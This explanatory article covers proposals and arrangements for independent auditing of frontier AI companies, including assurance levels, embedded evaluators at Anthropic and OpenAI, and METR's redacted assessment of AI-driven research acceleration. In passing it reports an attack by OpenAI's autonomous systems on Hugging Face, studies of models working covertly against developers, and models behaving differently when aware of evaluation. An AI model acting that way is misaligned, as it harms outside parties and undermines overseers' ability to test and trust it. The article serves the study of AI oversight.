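Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late, because by then a developer may have used a dangerous model internally for months. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it. Apollo Research was trying to become an evaluator inside AI companies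 when it wrote this, but the incident supports its case.

### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues set out their proposal for frontier AI auditing in January 2026. It applies to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files
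- theft of models or data, or tampering with them
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence

They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to machines.

The audit covers the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. A company may guard its public product but store the model where thieves can reach it. Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, as well as its models. Unexplained use of computing power, for instance, could point to an undisclosed training run.

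The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing use, and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
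| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, relevant internal messages, and all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and sites inspected at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1. The top two levels were not yet feasible when they wrote. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

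An audit team would need expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Few organisations have all of these, so a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. From AAL-2 upwards the auditors would need accreditation, so somebody has to create an accreditation scheme first. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and might require security clearances.

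That list does not include ethics. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. If all three are lax, a company could pass while taking risks that most people would refuse. The paper's contributors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the research lab Transluce, which all do this kind of work, so they know its difficulties first-hand and stand to benefit if demand for it grows.

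### Who sets the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI?

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to partner with external auditors or evaluators. That pledge alone does not settle what the auditors or evaluators may see or publish.

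Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

In November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the terms of several of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

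| Assessor and company | Subject | Who chooses the scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's claims about risk | METR does not fully control it, since Anthropic dropped one planned check | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI and Apollo Research agreed on four claims to assess | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
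| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | The agreement fixes the run and the access; METR sets priorities within them | OpenAI's general principles for assessors apply |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | OpenAI decides on any request for more access | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
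| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | The agreement is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work goes on |

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company's safety claim was wrong, because customers may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

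Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said these terms fall well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. An employee with a serious complaint might reasonably stay quiet under those rules.

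OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's and that Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The first pilot lasts only six weeks, compared with four months for Apollo Research. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

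Paid evaluation raises the same conflicts of interest as other paid assurance. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs and facilities. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting company Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

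### Is the claim supported, or is the release acceptable?

Under the scopes in the table, assessors check whether a company's statements about risk are true, or whether its tests and monitors work. None of the scopes includes judging whether the company should release a model.

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report illustrates the difference. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It did not say how much risk of catastrophe the public should have to accept in return for a better model.

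Assessors have good reason to stop there, since METR's staff have no more of a mandate than other experts to decide what risks the public should run. But if assessors judge only the claim, the company decides what is acceptable, as a provider does when it judges residual risk under the EU AI Act. The one modest safeguard in OpenAI's arrangement is that Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the organisation under assessment.

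### What METR could show about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Published in November 2026, it is METR's largest assessment of this kind at Anthropic so far. If AI helps to build better AI, each generation may arrive faster than the last, leaving less time to test it.

Bot Mutiny describes how METR assessed the pace of model improvement at Anthropic. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised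 them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Readers can examine part of the reasoning. METR used an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

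Readers cannot examine a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and chose to redact it. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. They matter because people drew large conclusions from the report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said that a naive extrapolation put AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. The redacted details on bottlenecks would be among the best evidence for or against this.

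Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since information that speeds up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But a company protecting its commercial lead would say the same, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Redaction was less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

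Access to the private report still made a difference. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also saw the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public description was accurate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

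METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little basis for that second judgement.

METR took no payment but was still under some pressure. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The assessment resembled AAL-2 in its length and use of interviews, but it covered one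 risk rather than the whole company, and AAL-2 auditors would expect to see records of how the company allocates computing power.

The public has to rely on METR's judgement, which is more credible than Anthropic's alone because METR saw the evidence and could say what was missing. A second reviewer would make it more credible still. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself. A regulator could do this now for a report like METR's, without passing secrets to competitors, if it had staff who could follow the argument.

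### Can AI supply the judgement?

Assessors already use AI for some of their work. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise records too sensitive for auditors to read directly. Deciding whether the evidence supports a conclusion takes a different skill from analysing or summarising it.

An assurer could test a model for that skill with seeded errors, for example by adding mistakes like Anthropic's miscounted survey answer to risk reports. The test would have to be fairly large, because a model that guessed which report was sounder in each of 100 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times out of 20. A score of 60 would therefore be weak evidence of judgement.

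It is harder to grade a model's broader judgements than its ability to find planted mistakes. Experts may disagree about whether a small staff survey can support a claim about catastrophe, leaving no agreed answer to compare with the model's. A model that reliably found planted mistakes could take over some of the checking, but people would still have to decide how much the evidence proves.

An AI reviewer that resembles the AI under review creates a further difficulty. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that found models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. An assessor who uses a company's own model to examine that company's evidence should at least repeat some of the analysis by hand or with a rival's model.

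Ordinary firms face a version of this problem too. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had let AI agents write its specifications and procedures. Specifications set the limits a product must meet, and procedures describe how staff should make or check it. If agents write both and no qualified person reviews them, the product can pass every later test and still be unsafe, because the tests may check for the wrong things. A specialist can read a specification much faster than they can follow an agent's every step, so this is one place where careful human review is still practical.
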